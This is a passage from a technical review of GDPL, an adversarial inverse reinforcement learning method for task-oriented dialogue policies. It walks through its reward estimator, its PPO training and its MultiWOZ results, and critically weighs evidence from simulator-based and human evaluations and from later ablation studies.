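GDPL replaces the list with a neural network and trains the reward and the policy together, so it never has to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem for each new reward.

The policy tries to produce dialogues in the proportions that the reward function predicts. Formally, it minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p_\omega$, a measure of difference that is zero only when two distributions are identical. This is equivalent to maximising

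$$J_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[R_\omega(\tau)] - \log Z_\omega + H(\pi_\theta).$$

The partition function doesn't depend on the policy's parameters $\theta$, so training can ignore it here. The remaining objective is the expected total reward plus the policy's entropy. In the earlier phone-number example, suppose giving the number earns 1.39 more than offering a booking. A policy that maximised reward alone would always give the number. With the entropy term, the best policy gives it $e^{1.39} \approx 4$ times as often as it offers a booking, which reproduces the clerks' 80/20 split.

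The estimator has its own objective. Takanobu and colleagues write $f_\omega(\tau)$ for the log-probability $\log p_\omega(\tau) = R_\omega(\tau) - \log Z_\omega$ and maximise its average over human dialogues minus its average over the policy's:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[f_\omega(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[f_\omega(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[R_\omega(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[R_\omega(\tau)].$$

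The partition function cancels because $\log Z_\omega$ is the same for every dialogue and lowers both averages equally. The resulting gradient is only approximate, because GDPL compares human dialogues with those the policy produces, whereas the exact gradient compares them with those the current reward function predicts. The two comparisons agree only when the policy has been fully optimized for the latest reward.

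A total for the whole dialogue doesn't show which turns helped, and totals vary with the length of the conversation, which makes learning noisy. Takanobu and colleagues therefore apply the same idea to single state-action pairs:

$$J_f = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \text{human}}[f_\omega(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \text{policy}}[f_\omega(s,a)].$$

At each turn, the policy receives the reward

$$\hat r(s,a) = f_\omega(s,a) - \log \pi_\theta(a|s).$$

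The second part is the entropy term, spread over the turns. It adds 0.69 to the score of an action the policy takes half the time and 4.61 to that of one it takes 1% of the time.

The step to single state-action pairs is less rigorous than the derivation before it. The network's output $f_\omega(s,a)$ is no longer the log-probability of a dialogue, and the new objective does not determine its overall level. Adding 1 to every output, or subtracting 1, leaves $J_f$ unchanged but brings back the incentive to lengthen or shorten the dialogue.

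The objective also has no upper limit. If the policy chooses each of the two actions half the time, $J_f$ for this state is $(0.8 - 0.5)f_{\text{phone}} + (0.2 - 0.5)f_{\text{booking}} = 0.3(f_{\text{phone}} - f_{\text{booking}})$, which keeps increasing as the gap between the two scores widens. Shimoyama and colleagues point out that a fully optimised estimator would give $+\infty$ to every pair more common in the human dialogues and $-\infty$ to every pair more common in the policy's.

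The policy's response limits the scores. If the gap reaches 3, the best policy gives the phone number 95% of the time. The objective is then −0.15 times the gap, so the next update narrows the gap. At a gap of 1.39, the policy matches the clerks and the estimator stops changing. Reaching that balance requires updating both networks often and in small steps.

### One round of training

The policy first learns by imitation, making five passes through the clerks' recorded choices. Each round of GDPL then goes as follows:

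1. Draw a random batch of human dialogues from the corpus.
2. Run the policy against the user simulator to produce a batch of its own dialogues.
3. Update the estimator to score the human pairs higher and the policy's pairs lower.
4. Use the updated estimator to calculate $\hat r$ for every turn of the policy's dialogues.
5. Update the policy with PPO, along with a second network, $V(s)$, that predicts the total reward from state $s$ onwards.

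PPO begins by calculating how much better each turn went than predicted:

$$\delta_t = \hat r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

It then adds later surprises to $\delta_t$, with decreasing weight, to get the action's advantage, $\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda \hat A_{t+1}$. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and $\lambda$ at 0.95, a surprise ten turns later is multiplied by about 0.54. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

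PPO also limits how far the policy moves in one update. Once an action's probability has changed by 20% in the favoured direction, changing it further does not improve the objective. For example, raising an action's probability from 50% to 60% can improve the objective, but raising it above 60% brings no further improvement. This limit is useful with a learned reward because the estimator has trained only on dialogues from the human corpus and from recent versions of the policy, so its scores for very different dialogues may be meaningless.

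### Giving credit before the booking

Takanobu and colleagues build the estimator from two smaller networks, following Fu and colleagues:

$$f(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = g(s_t, a_t) + \gamma h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t).$$

The network $g$ scores the action itself. The network $h$ scores how promising a state is, so the rest of the formula rewards an action for leading to a better state. Suppose a dialogue has three turns, $\gamma$ is 1, and only the booking has value of its own.

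| Turn | $g$ | $h$ before | $h$ after | Reward $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System finds out the user's constraints | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 0 = 2 |
| System finds a suitable restaurant | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 + 5 − 2 = 3 |
| System books the table | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 |

The rewards add up to 10, the value of the booking. Each intermediate value of $h$ is added once and subtracted once, so $h$ moves some of the credit to earlier turns without changing the total. If the system discarded the constraints after the first turn and had to ask again, it would lose 2 points and then regain them, so it would gain nothing from $h$ by repeating the question. Fu and colleagues explain that a term of this form never changes which policy is best. Many different rewards can therefore account for the same human behaviour.

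Takanobu and colleagues show the rewards that a trained estimator gave in the restaurant and train conversation described at the start.

| System's move | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reports three matching restaurants | −0.94 |
| Gives a name and address | −0.91 |
| Books the table | −0.39 |
| Asks where the train journey starts and ends | −0.33 |
| Asks for the departure time | −0.18 |
| Offers the 21:29 train | 0.25 |
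| Gives the train's ID | 1.1 |

They interpret the rise as a sign that the reward reflects the state of the dialogue, starting low because the system doesn't yet know what the user wants. That's plausible, but a function that only counted turns would rise too. The table booking earned a negative reward even though it was exactly what the user had asked for. Learning depends on whether the booking earned more than the other actions available at that point, but the illustration includes only the action the policy chose.

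### The same reward inside a classifier

Fu and colleagues trained their reward differently. They put $f$ inside a discriminator of the form

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a|s)}$$

and trained $D$ as an ordinary classifier of expert and policy actions. An ordinary discriminator has to learn the whole ratio of human to machine frequency. Here the policy's probability $\pi(a|s)$ is already known, so the network only has to learn the human part. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) had shown that adversarial training with a known generator probability is mathematically equivalent to a form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

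Using the log-odds as the reward gives

$$\log D - \log(1-D) = \log\frac{e^f}{e^f+\pi} - \log\frac{\pi}{e^f+\pi} = f(s,a) - \log\pi(a|s),$$

which is the same formula as GDPL's reward. The difference lies in how $f$ is trained. When the policy matches the experts, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, so $e^f$ must equal the experts' own probability of taking the action. In the example, $f$ is log 0.8 = −0.22 for the phone number and log 0.2 = −1.61 for the booking. This fixes the level of the scores as well as the gap between them, while GDPL's objective leaves the level open.

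It also makes $f$ reusable, unlike GAIL's final discriminator. A new policy that starts at 50/50 and trains on the frozen $f$ receives a reward of −0.22 + 0.69 = 0.47 for the phone number and −1.61 + 0.69 = −0.92 for the booking. Both rewards are zero when the policy reaches 80/20. If the policy overshoots, the $-\log\pi$ term pushes it back without any update to the estimator.

Takanobu and colleagues dropped this form because adversarial classifiers can have unstable or vanishing gradients. If $D$ is already 0.99 on a human action, the gradient of $\log D$ with respect to $f$ is only 0.01, so the estimator nearly stops learning from that action. In GDPL the corresponding gradient is always 1. GDPL's direct objective did better in their comparison, though it lacks the classifier's natural stopping point. They also let $g$ depend on the action, but Fu and colleagues' guarantee of recovering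 the true reward holds only if $g$ depends on the state alone.

Before GDPL, *Dialogue Generation* (2018) applied adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to the wording of replies, on the assumption that a true reward function guides how people respond to each other. It estimated the reward of an unfinished dialogue by sampling ways to complete it.

### What the estimator receives

GDPL's estimator receives the same dialogue state as the policy (the latest acts, the tracked constraints and requests, and the number of database matches), plus the system's chosen action and the state that follows. It never receives the user goal and outputs only a score. At most, it can learn which actions clerks tended to take after users said certain things, and so reflect what such users typically wanted. Takanobu and colleagues' claim that their method "infers the user goal" is therefore too strong.

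Suppose two people have asked for a cheap hotel in the centre, and one also wants parking but hasn't mentioned it. The inputs are identical, so booking a hotel without parking gets the same score for both unless the person who wants parking then objects. The objection appears in the next state and can lower the score through $h$. Takanobu and colleagues reproduce a failed dialogue in which a policy trained on the handcrafted reward keeps replying with a hotel's name while the user repeatedly asks for its area. An estimator could learn to penalise this, since human clerks rarely leave a user repeating the same question. There is no such evidence in the dialogue when a user forgets to ask for something or politely accepts the wrong thing.

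The estimator can score the decision to name a hotel at a given point in the conversation, but not the hotel itself, because the database supplies the name only after the policy has acted.

Differences between real and simulated users could also distort the scores. The human examples contain real people playing tourists, while the policy's examples contain a simulator. Because the state includes what the user just said, the estimator could give lower scores to states where the user sounds simulated, even if the system acted just as a clerk would. The policy might then learn to steer the simulator towards more typical replies, which wouldn't necessarily help users find a hotel.

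### Later rewards for single turns

GDPL needs a label for every state and every system act in the human dialogues, and labeling them takes a lot of work. *Semi-Supervised Dialogue Policy Learning via Stochastic Reward Estimation* (Huang, Qi and colleagues, 2020) does without most of the system act labels. Its method predicts each missing act from the clerk's words and from how the state changed afterwards. It represents each act as a list of numbers, and acts with similar effects have similar lists, so a wrong prediction can still be close to the right one.

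A recurrent network then learns to predict the clerk's next act from the dialogue so far. The reward for an action is the log of the probability that this network gives it:

$$r_t = \log p(a_t \mid \text{dialogue so far}).$$

This reward closely resembles the $f$ that Fu and colleagues' classifier should learn, which is also the log of the expert's probability. Huang and colleagues learn it directly from human dialogues, without examples from the policy. But the formula has no $-\log\pi$ term, so in the phone-number example, a policy that maximised this reward alone would never offer a booking.

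They tested the method on MultiWOZ, varying the share of dialogues that were fully labelled. The rest were missing system acts. The table gives the task success rate. GDPL could use only the fully labelled dialogues, while the other two methods used all the dialogues.

| Share fully labelled | GDPL | GDPL's reward with the learned acts | Huang and colleagues' full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5% | 65.6% | 72.7% |
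| 10% | 53.2% | 71.1% | 81.8% |
| 20% | 59.1% | 78.0% | 86.7% |

At 10%, the full method beat GDPL by 28.6 points. Most of this gain, 17.9 points, came from the learned acts, which make better use of the human dialogues. The other 10.7 points came from the new reward, which scores turns differently. When the other 90% of the dialogues had neither state nor act labels, the full method still succeeded 72.4% of the time.

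Hou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Imperfect also Deserves Reward*, addressed a different weakness. A single score treats an action as simply more or less human, even if only part of it is wrong. If a user asks about trains and the system immediately issues a booking reference, it has chosen the right domain but the wrong act. Hou and colleagues trained three discriminators, for the domain, the act and the slot, whose outputs are $y_d$, $y_a$ and $y_s$. Each reward depends on the one before it:

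$$R_d = y_d, \qquad R_a = y_a\,\sigma(\tau(R_d + b)), \qquad R_s = y_s\,\sigma(\tau(R_a + b)).$$

$\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ and $b$ are settings that control how strictly an early mistake cancels later credit. If the premature booking scores 0.9 for its domain, 0.1 for its act and 0.9 for its slot, then with illustrative settings of $\tau = 10$ and $b = -0.5$, the three rewards are 0.90, 0.10 and 0.02. One version of the method uses only the last reward, so the action gets almost no reward. Another uses the average, 0.34, which gives partial credit for the right domain.

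Hou and colleagues trained the discriminators before the policy, with negative examples from a separate generator, and then kept them fixed. They added the discriminators' scores to the handcrafted reward, so training still needed the user's goal. The results depended heavily on the learning algorithm. With DQN, which learns the value of each action and picks the action with the highest value, success rose from 84.3% under the handcrafted reward alone to 99.0% with the stricter version. With PPO, the averaged version raised success only from 86.1% to 87.9%, and the stricter one lowered it to 80.6%. Hou and colleagues suggest that rewards close to 0 or 1 make PPO's gradients too steep. GDPL reached 79.3% in the same experiments, below PPO with the handcrafted reward alone.

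Hou and colleagues also tested the rewards as classifiers. They took 7,372 state-action pairs from human dialogues and made an equal number of bad pairs by keeping each state and substituting a random action from a different domain. Both combined rewards classified 87% of the pairs correctly, compared with 79% for the single discriminator of Li and colleagues. But the domain discriminator alone scored 86%. Because every bad action came from the wrong domain, a reward could do well on this test by detecting replies about trains to someone who wanted a hotel, and still be unable to tell a helpful answer about hotels from an unhelpful one.

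## Did the per-turn reward help agents complete users' tasks?

Takanobu and colleagues tested GDPL on MultiWOZ tasks, with the agenda-based simulator playing the user. They compared it with two policies that learned from the handcrafted reward. One used PPO, as GDPL does, and the other used ACER, which reuses past dialogues so that it needs fewer new ones. They also tested Liu and Lane's method, where a discriminator scores only the finished dialogue. All the policies started with the same imitation training. The last row of the table gives the scores of the human conversations in the test set.

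| Reward | Task success | Match rate | Inform F1 | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted, with ACER | 50.8% | 62.83% | 77.98% | 10.49 |
| Handcrafted, with PPO | 59.1% | 69.09% | 83.34% | 9.83 |
| Liu and Lane's discriminator | 61.2% | 62.60% | 81.20% | 12.47 |
| GDPL, paid only at the end | 76.4% | 77.56% | 88.39% | 7.49 |
| GDPL, classifier form | 80.5% | 80.43% | 93.21% | 7.86 |
| GDPL | 86.5% | 83.90% | 94.97% | 7.64 |
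| Human conversations | 75.0% | 95.29% | 66.89% | 7.37 |

GDPL and the PPO policy differ only in their reward, so the reward accounts for the gain of 27.4 percentage points. This is impressive because PPO's handcrafted reward had access to the user's goal and GDPL's did not. With 1,000 simulated test dialogues, the difference has a standard error of about 1.9 points. However, the results include only one figure per method, and training the same method twice can produce quite different results, so the smaller gaps in the table deserve some caution.

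Nearly all of the gain came from goals that span more than one domain, as the success rates by number of domains show.

| Domains in the goal | Handcrafted, with PPO | Liu and Lane's discriminator | GDPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.4% | 84.2% | 93.9% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 44.0% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 73.3% | 74.1% |

On single-domain tasks, the handcrafted reward worked almost as well as the per-turn reward. A policy that is still learning can sometimes book a restaurant by luck, but it will rarely get the hotel and the taxi right too. On longer tasks, the success bonus was therefore probably too rare for the policy to learn much from it.

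The discriminator did much better with three domains than with two, which is odd. Takanobu and colleagues point out that most taxi requests occur in three-domain dialogues, and that taxis have the fewest details to get right. This can't be the whole explanation, because a dialogue succeeds only if the other two domains go well too.

### How much did the timing matter?

To test whether feedback at every turn was responsible for the gain over the handcrafted reward, Takanobu and colleagues trained a version of GDPL that added up the turn scores and gave the total only at the end of the dialogue. It succeeded in 76.4% of dialogues, 17.3 points more than the agent trained with the handcrafted reward. Giving the reward at every turn added another 10.1 points.

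Most of the improvement thus came from what the reward measured rather than when it arrived. One likely reason is that a sum of turn scores can reflect partial success. If a policy handles the restaurant and the train well but fails to book the hotel, the handcrafted reward gives it the same −40 as a policy that got everything wrong. The sum can rank the first policy higher, so learning can start before any dialogue fully succeeds.

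Liu and Lane's reward is also given at the end of the dialogue, but agents trained with it had a success rate 15.2 points lower than those trained with GDPL's end-of-dialogue version. Scoring turns separately may make better use of the corpus. A MultiWOZ dialogue has about seven turns, so it provides about seven examples for GDPL's estimator but only one for a discriminator of whole dialogues.

The other variation put GDPL's reward inside Fu and colleagues' classifier, and task success fell to 80.5%. Takanobu and colleagues conclude that training the score directly is more stable. They may be right, but a six-point difference between single training runs is weak evidence.

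### How could an imitator outscore the people it imitated?

GDPL's success rate was 11.5 points higher than that of the human conversations, which Takanobu and colleagues had intended as an upper bound. But GDPL was tested with a simulated user rather than human customers. The customers sometimes forgot to ask for things on their list, while the simulator keeps every request on its agenda until it has asked, and asks again if the system gives only part of the answer.

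Suppose a clerk answers every question correctly, but a quarter of customers forget to ask for something. The clerk's measured success rate is 75%, but it would be 100% with the simulator. A policy that copied the clerk imperfectly could easily score somewhere in between, and so score higher than the clerk without doing anything better.

The goals also differed. The human customers followed goals the corpus designers had assigned, while the simulator built new ones by sampling constraints and requests according to how often each occurred in the corpus.

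The match rate, which measures bookings, doesn't fall when someone forgets to ask a question, so it allows a somewhat fairer comparison. The clerks scored 95.29% and GDPL 83.90%. To find out which is better at the job, researchers would have to test both with the same kind of user, by having clerks serve the simulator or GDPL serve people.

### What does the simulator reveal about the goal?

GDPL's reward estimator never receives the user goal, but the user simulator does, and its replies carry information about the goal into training. Takanobu and colleagues give an example in which the simulated user asks for a museum's address, postcode and entrance fee. The PPO policy leaves out the fee, and the user asks for it again. If this happened while GDPL was training, the repeated question would appear in the next dialogue state. The estimator could then penalise the omission, and the policy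 could learn to give all the requested information at once.

The simulator provides similar information when it corrects a misunderstanding or rejects an unsuitable hotel. It also says goodbye only when its agenda is empty, so a goodbye shows that it has nothing left to ask. Although GDPL removes the goal from the reward formula, it still trains against a simulator that is given the goal and acts on it consistently.

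How much this helps depends on the simulator. In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) had people rate six simulated restaurant customers on how well they kept to their goals. Five scored between 4.58 and 4.98, including all three that followed an agenda. The sixth, an end-to-end neural network, scored 3.18. *A Corpus-free State2Seq User Simulator for Task-oriented Dialogue* (2019) found that policies trained with several other learned simulators did worse than those trained with an agenda-based one, and attributed this to inaccurate replies that misled the policy.

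GDPL's results with the neural simulator VHUS fit this explanation. Its success rate was only 19.7%, compared with 18.6% for ACER, 18.3% for PPO and 16.4% for Liu and Lane's method. GDPL had the highest match rate of the four (36.21%) but the lowest inform F1 (52.58%). Takanobu and colleagues see the success rates as a sign that GDPL's reward is more robust than Liu and Lane's. If this test also used 1,000 dialogues, GDPL's lead over ACER is well within sampling error, and its lead over Liu and Lane's method is just under two standard errors.

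VHUS may be too erratic for any policy to serve. According to *GenTUS* (2022), it often produces acts that make no sense in the domain, and nothing in its design prevents this. But we would also expect the collapse if GDPL's advantage depends on a user who reacts to mistakes consistently. Testing each policy with the simulator it hadn't trained on would help separate the two explanations, but Takanobu and colleagues report no such test.

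### Does the learned reward track success?

Takanobu and colleagues also checked the reward directly by adding up the discounted turn scores in each of GDPL's 1,000 dialogues with the agenda-based simulator. They grouped the totals by whether the dialogue got a full score on each measure.

| Measure | Mean total, full marks | Mean total, otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Requested information | 8.41 (903 dialogues) | −99.95 (76 dialogues) |
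| Bookings | 10.59 (450 dialogues) | −48.15 (99 dialogues) |
| Task success | 11.18 (865 dialogues) | −71.62 (135 dialogues) |

They emphasise that the totals are positive for good dialogues and negative for the rest, but the signs mean very little. 865 × 11.18 and 135 × 71.62 both come to about 9,670, so the average over all 1,000 dialogues is zero, as it is in the other two rows. The researchers seem to have subtracted the mean before reporting the totals. If so, any score that was even slightly higher for successes would show the same pattern of signs.

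The gap of 82.8 points between successes and failures is better evidence, but it could reflect the length of the dialogue or how much the user had to repeat. Most of the long dialogues in these experiments failed. An estimator could give −3 whenever the user has to repeat a question, and 0 otherwise. A dialogue with 25 repetitions would then total −75 before discounting, even though the estimator couldn't distinguish a suitable hotel from an unsuitable one.

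This is an inference, since Takanobu and colleagues didn't compare successful and failed dialogues of the same length. The table gives it some support, because the gap is 108 points for requested information and only 59 for bookings. The simulator repeats an unanswered request, which lengthens the dialogue, but a wrong booking doesn't necessarily lengthen it. The support is limited because the two groups of failures are small and may overlap.

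The example conversation about a restaurant and a train points the same way. Its highest reward, 1.4, went to the system's final goodbye, which was worth more than finding the train or booking the table. With this simulator, reaching the goodbye usually means that the requests have been dealt with, so the high score makes sense, but people also end conversations because they are fed up. (The eight rewards in that conversation add up to zero too, so the negative score for booking the table may only mean that it was below the average.)

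A reward that detects repetition would still be useful, since real users dislike repeating themselves. It would also make the policy's dialogues more like human ones. GDPL's distribution of dialogue lengths was the closest to that of the human conversations, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.238, compared with 0.639 for PPO and 1.069 for Liu and Lane's method. But methods with more human-like dialogue lengths don't always succeed more often, since Liu and Lane's method had a slightly higher success rate than PPO.

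### What did human judges think?

People evaluated GDPL by reading dialogues. Takanobu and colleagues took 300 goals from the test set and used 100 to compare GDPL with each other method. For each goal, they ran both policies with the agenda-based simulator and used templates to turn the dialogue acts into sentences. Three crowdworkers then read the goal and the two dialogues and chose the better one by majority vote.

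| GDPL against | Task success: won, drew, lost | Efficiency: won, drew, lost | Quality: won, drew, lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACER | 52, 30, 18 | 55, 25, 20 | 44, 32, 24 |
| PPO | 59, 31, 10 | 74, 13, 13 | 56, 26, 18 |
| Liu and Lane's method | 61, 24, 15 | 69, 19, 12 | 49, 25, 26 |

Quality here meant avoiding redundant information and inappropriate replies. GDPL's lead was statistically significant everywhere except on quality against ACER.

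The judges seem to have had a broader idea of success than the automatic measure. They favored GDPL on task success in 59 of 100 pairs. PPO failed in 40.9% of its simulated dialogues, so by the automatic measure GDPL should have won only about 41 pairs, even if it had succeeded every time PPO failed. Perhaps the judges counted a partly completed task as more successful than one with nothing completed, or preferred the dialogue that ran more smoothly. Their preferences provide some evidence that GDPL's advantage isn't just a product of how the measure is defined.

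The judges' assessments provide no evidence about how GDPL performs with real users. In every dialogue they read, the customer was the agenda-based simulator, which never forgets or loses patience. The judges could see whether the system answered the simulator's questions, but not whether it would have understood a person who phrased them differently.

### Do simulator scores predict success with people?

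GDPL's success rate was much lower in a more realistic simulation. *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) tested GDPL in a complete system that had to understand and produce sentences. The agenda-based simulator again played the user, but now it also communicated in sentences. Dialogues that took more than 20 turns counted as failures. GDPL succeeded in 54.1% of dialogues, while a handwritten policy in the same system succeeded in 80.9%.

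In a separate test with 100 goals for each number of domains, GDPL succeeded on 21% of the three-domain goals and the handwritten policy on 69%. In the original experiment, GDPL had gained the most over the handcrafted reward on three-domain goals. One possible cause of the low success rate, which the study did not test, is that GDPL learned from dialogue acts that were always correct, so a misunderstood sentence could lead it into states that were not in its training.

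The researchers then had 100 crowdworkers talk to each of five systems. GDPL was not among them.

| System | Success with the simulator | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten policy | 80.9% | 62% |
| Single network from the user's words to the reply | 48.5% | 23% |
| Policy that writes its own replies | 47.7% | 23% |
| The same policy with a neural state tracker | 40.4% | 14% |
| Handwritten policy with a neural state tracker | 27.8% | 27% |

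The simulator correctly identified the best system, but overestimated four of the five systems by at least 17 points. It also ranked the last system in the table lowest, although that system came second in tests with people. With 100 people per system, the difference between 27% and 23% could easily be chance, but the difference between 27% and 14% probably isn't. For individual systems, the correlation between simulated and human results ranged from 0.46 to 0.72. Takanobu and colleagues concluded that simulation is a reasonable substitute for human testing early in development, though it greatly overestimates performance.

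Policies can transfer to people much better in a smaller domain. Kreyssig and colleagues (2018), in *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained restaurant policies with either an agenda-based simulator or a neural one that had learned from DSTC2. On average, the agenda-trained policies succeeded in 99.5% of dialogues with their own simulator but only 45.5% with the neural one. The two that the researchers tested with real users succeeded in 88.5% and 90.0% of dialogues. Poor results with an unfamiliar simulator, such as GDPL's with VHUS, therefore don't prove that a policy will fail with people.

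The policies trained with the neural simulator did slightly better with people, at 91.8% and 93.4%. Among the policies trained with each simulator, the one that did best with people had also done best on the other simulator. The differences are under two points, with 250 dialogues per policy, so this could be chance. But it fits a wider pattern in which policies adapt to the quirks of the simulator they train with. *ConvLab-3* (2022) trained policies by PPO with three simulators and found that the agenda-trained policy excelled only when tested with the agenda-based simulator. *A Generative User Simulator with GPT-based Architecture and Goal State Tracking* (2022) reports a similar result. GDPL's 86.5% comes from the simulator it trained with, so part of that score may reflect adaptation to that simulator.

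Simulators built on large language models haven't removed the problem. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with 1,000 real conversations and found that simulated users tend not to introduce the communication difficulties that real users do. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on success rates. It used τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles airline and retail customers, and had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most of the general-purpose simulators produced a higher rate than people did. These simulators tended to give all the details at the start and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake.

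Zhou and colleagues also asked the participants whether the agent had completed the task, and their answers often contradicted the automatic check, which compares the final state of the database with the expected one. Of the conversations that the check marked as failures, participants judged 70.6% successful. Of those it marked as successes, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. GDPL's task success is a different automatic measure, but it also compares the outcome with a list written in advance, and GDPL's tests had no human users to ask whether the task was completed.

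## Is the adversarial training what produces the gains?

GDPL's policy was first trained to imitate human clerks, then trained with a simulator, using a reward from an estimator that was being trained against it. Takanobu and colleagues changed the reward but kept the imitation and simulator training, so their results don't show whether a policy needs an adversarial reward to reach 86.5%. Three later studies removed or replaced parts of the method, and in each, an alternative without an adversarial loop did at least as well as GDPL.

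### Imitation with a better output layer

Ziming Li, Julia Kiseleva and Maarten de Rijke wrote *Rethinking Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* partly because they had doubts about user simulators. Engineers can write an agent's rules by hand for a simple task, and for a complicated one, writing rules for a realistic user may be no easier than writing them for the agent. Li and colleagues therefore trained several policies on the MultiWOZ dialogues alone and used the agenda-based simulator only for testing. They also reran GDPL and its closest rivals, which train with that simulator. The figures are averages over five runs.

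| Method | Practises with the simulator | Task success | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted reward, with PPO | Yes | 57.4% | 15.56 |
| GAIL | Yes | 80.5% | 7.96 |
| GDPL | Yes | 81.7% | 7.80 |
| Imitation, with GDPL's policy network | No | 57.2% | 12.66 |
| Imitation, choosing acts one after another | No | 81.6% | 9.03 |
| Imitation, with a separate output layer for each act | No | 86.3% | 9.33 |
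| Adversarial training without a simulator | No | 87.4% | 8.80 |

PPO with the handcrafted reward did no better than plain imitation with the same network, so GDPL beat both by about 24 points. But changing the output layer raised imitation by 29 points without any reward.

The change looks minor. A system turn can combine any of 166 acts, and the improved network gives each act its own small layer, which selects the act if its "select" output is higher than its "don't select" output. The network has 133,000 parameters, fewer than the plain one's 184,000. Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke think the separate layers filter out irrelevant information, but they didn't test this. Whatever the cause, two imitators differ by 29 points, so it is hard to attribute smaller differences to the reward when the methods also use different networks.

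The improved imitator beats GDPL only when compared with GDPL's rerun score. Its 86.3% is almost identical to GDPL's original score, so it's safer to conclude that imitation matched GDPL. Even that is notable, because GDPL, unlike the imitator, had trained with the simulator used for testing. Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke didn't try GDPL with the improved network, so we don't know whether GDPL's reward would have improved a good imitator.

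### Passing a gradient through a choice

The method with the best score in the table is adversarial but uses neither reinforcement learning nor a simulator. It takes a state from a human dialogue, has the policy choose acts, and trains a reward model to score the human's choices above the policy's. It then updates the policy to raise the score of the policy's choices. This update requires a gradient, which a choice between "select" and "don't select" normally blocks.

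The Gumbel-Softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, introduced, gets round this in two steps. It first moves the randomness outside the network. To sample from options with probabilities $p_i$, draw a random number $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$ for each, with $u_i$ uniform between 0 and 1, and pick the option with the largest $\log p_i + g_i$. This picks each option with exactly its probability $p_i$. The next step replaces "pick the largest" with a smooth function:

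$$y_i = \frac{e^{(\log p_i + g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\log p_j + g_j)/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how closely $y$ resembles a definite choice. Suppose the policy gives equal probability to offering a booking and not offering one, so both options have $\log p = -0.69$, and the random numbers added to these are 0.9 for "select" and 0.1 for "don't select". The totals are 0.21 and −0.59, so "select" is chosen. At $\tau = 1$, the smooth value $y$ for "select" is 0.69, and raising the log-odds of "select" slightly would raise $y$ at a rate of 0.21. At $\tau = 0.1$, $y$ is 0.9997, which is nearly a definite choice, but the rate falls to 0.003.

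Low temperatures therefore make most draws uninformative, while the rare near-ties produce very large gradients. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which smaller values of $\tau$ give low bias but high variance. Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke used $\tau = 0.005$, where about one draw in 80 supplies nearly all of the gradient for an evenly balanced choice. They also used the "straight-through" variant, which sends the definite choice to the reward model and uses the smooth version only to calculate the gradient.

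The trick works for the system's acts, but not for the user's reply, which comes from outside the network. The method therefore never continues a conversation past the policy's choice. It scores single decisions in states that human clerks reached, which makes it closer to behavioural cloning than to GAIL. One advantage is that the human and machine examples share the same states, so the reward model can't use signs of a simulated user to tell them apart.

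The adversarially trained policy scored only 1.1 points higher than the improved imitator it started from, so the adversarial stage added very little when the imitator was good.

### How the gain depends on the starting policy

Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke repeated the training with smaller shares of the human dialogues. Each adversarial method appears to the right of the imitator it extends.

| Share of dialogues | Plain imitator | GDPL | Improved imitator | Adversarial, no simulator |
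|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31.7% | 21.2% | 27.0% | 37.2% |
| 40% | 59.0% | 68.0% | 79.4% | 81.6% |
| 70% | 53.6% | 73.3% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| 100% | 57.2% | 81.7% | 86.3% | 87.4% |

With a tenth of the data, GDPL made its starting policy worse. Its gain then grew from 9 points to 24.5 as the data increased, although the plain imitator barely improved after 40%. The extra dialogues probably helped the reward estimator, which needs enough human examples to recognise what clerks do. (The low score at 10% is not a stable property of GDPL. Huang and colleagues got 53.2% from it with the same share of labelled dialogues.)

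The researchers conclude that adversarial agents owe most of their performance to the supervised stage. That describes their own adversarial method well, but GDPL gained a great deal from its adversarial stage when it had all the data. A better summary is that the adversarial stage improved a GDPL policy that had been poor at imitation, and that good imitation could also be achieved another way.

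Crowdworkers also read pairs of simulated dialogues and picked the agent that gave the better user experience, which produced a different ranking. GDPL beat the improved imitator 50 to 42 and the simulator-free adversarial method 51 to 39, but the imitator that chooses acts one after another beat GDPL 50 to 44. The remaining pairs were ties. With 100 pairs in each comparison, chance could easily account for any of these margins.

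Still, readers have a plausible reason to prefer GDPL to agents with higher success rates. The reported recall and F1 imply a precision of roughly 0.85 for GDPL and 0.78 for the simulator-free method, so the simulator-free method gave more information that users hadn't requested. Task success doesn't penalise this, so some of the advantage of the methods at the bottom of the table may come from telling users more than they asked for.

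### A discriminator frozen before the policy trains

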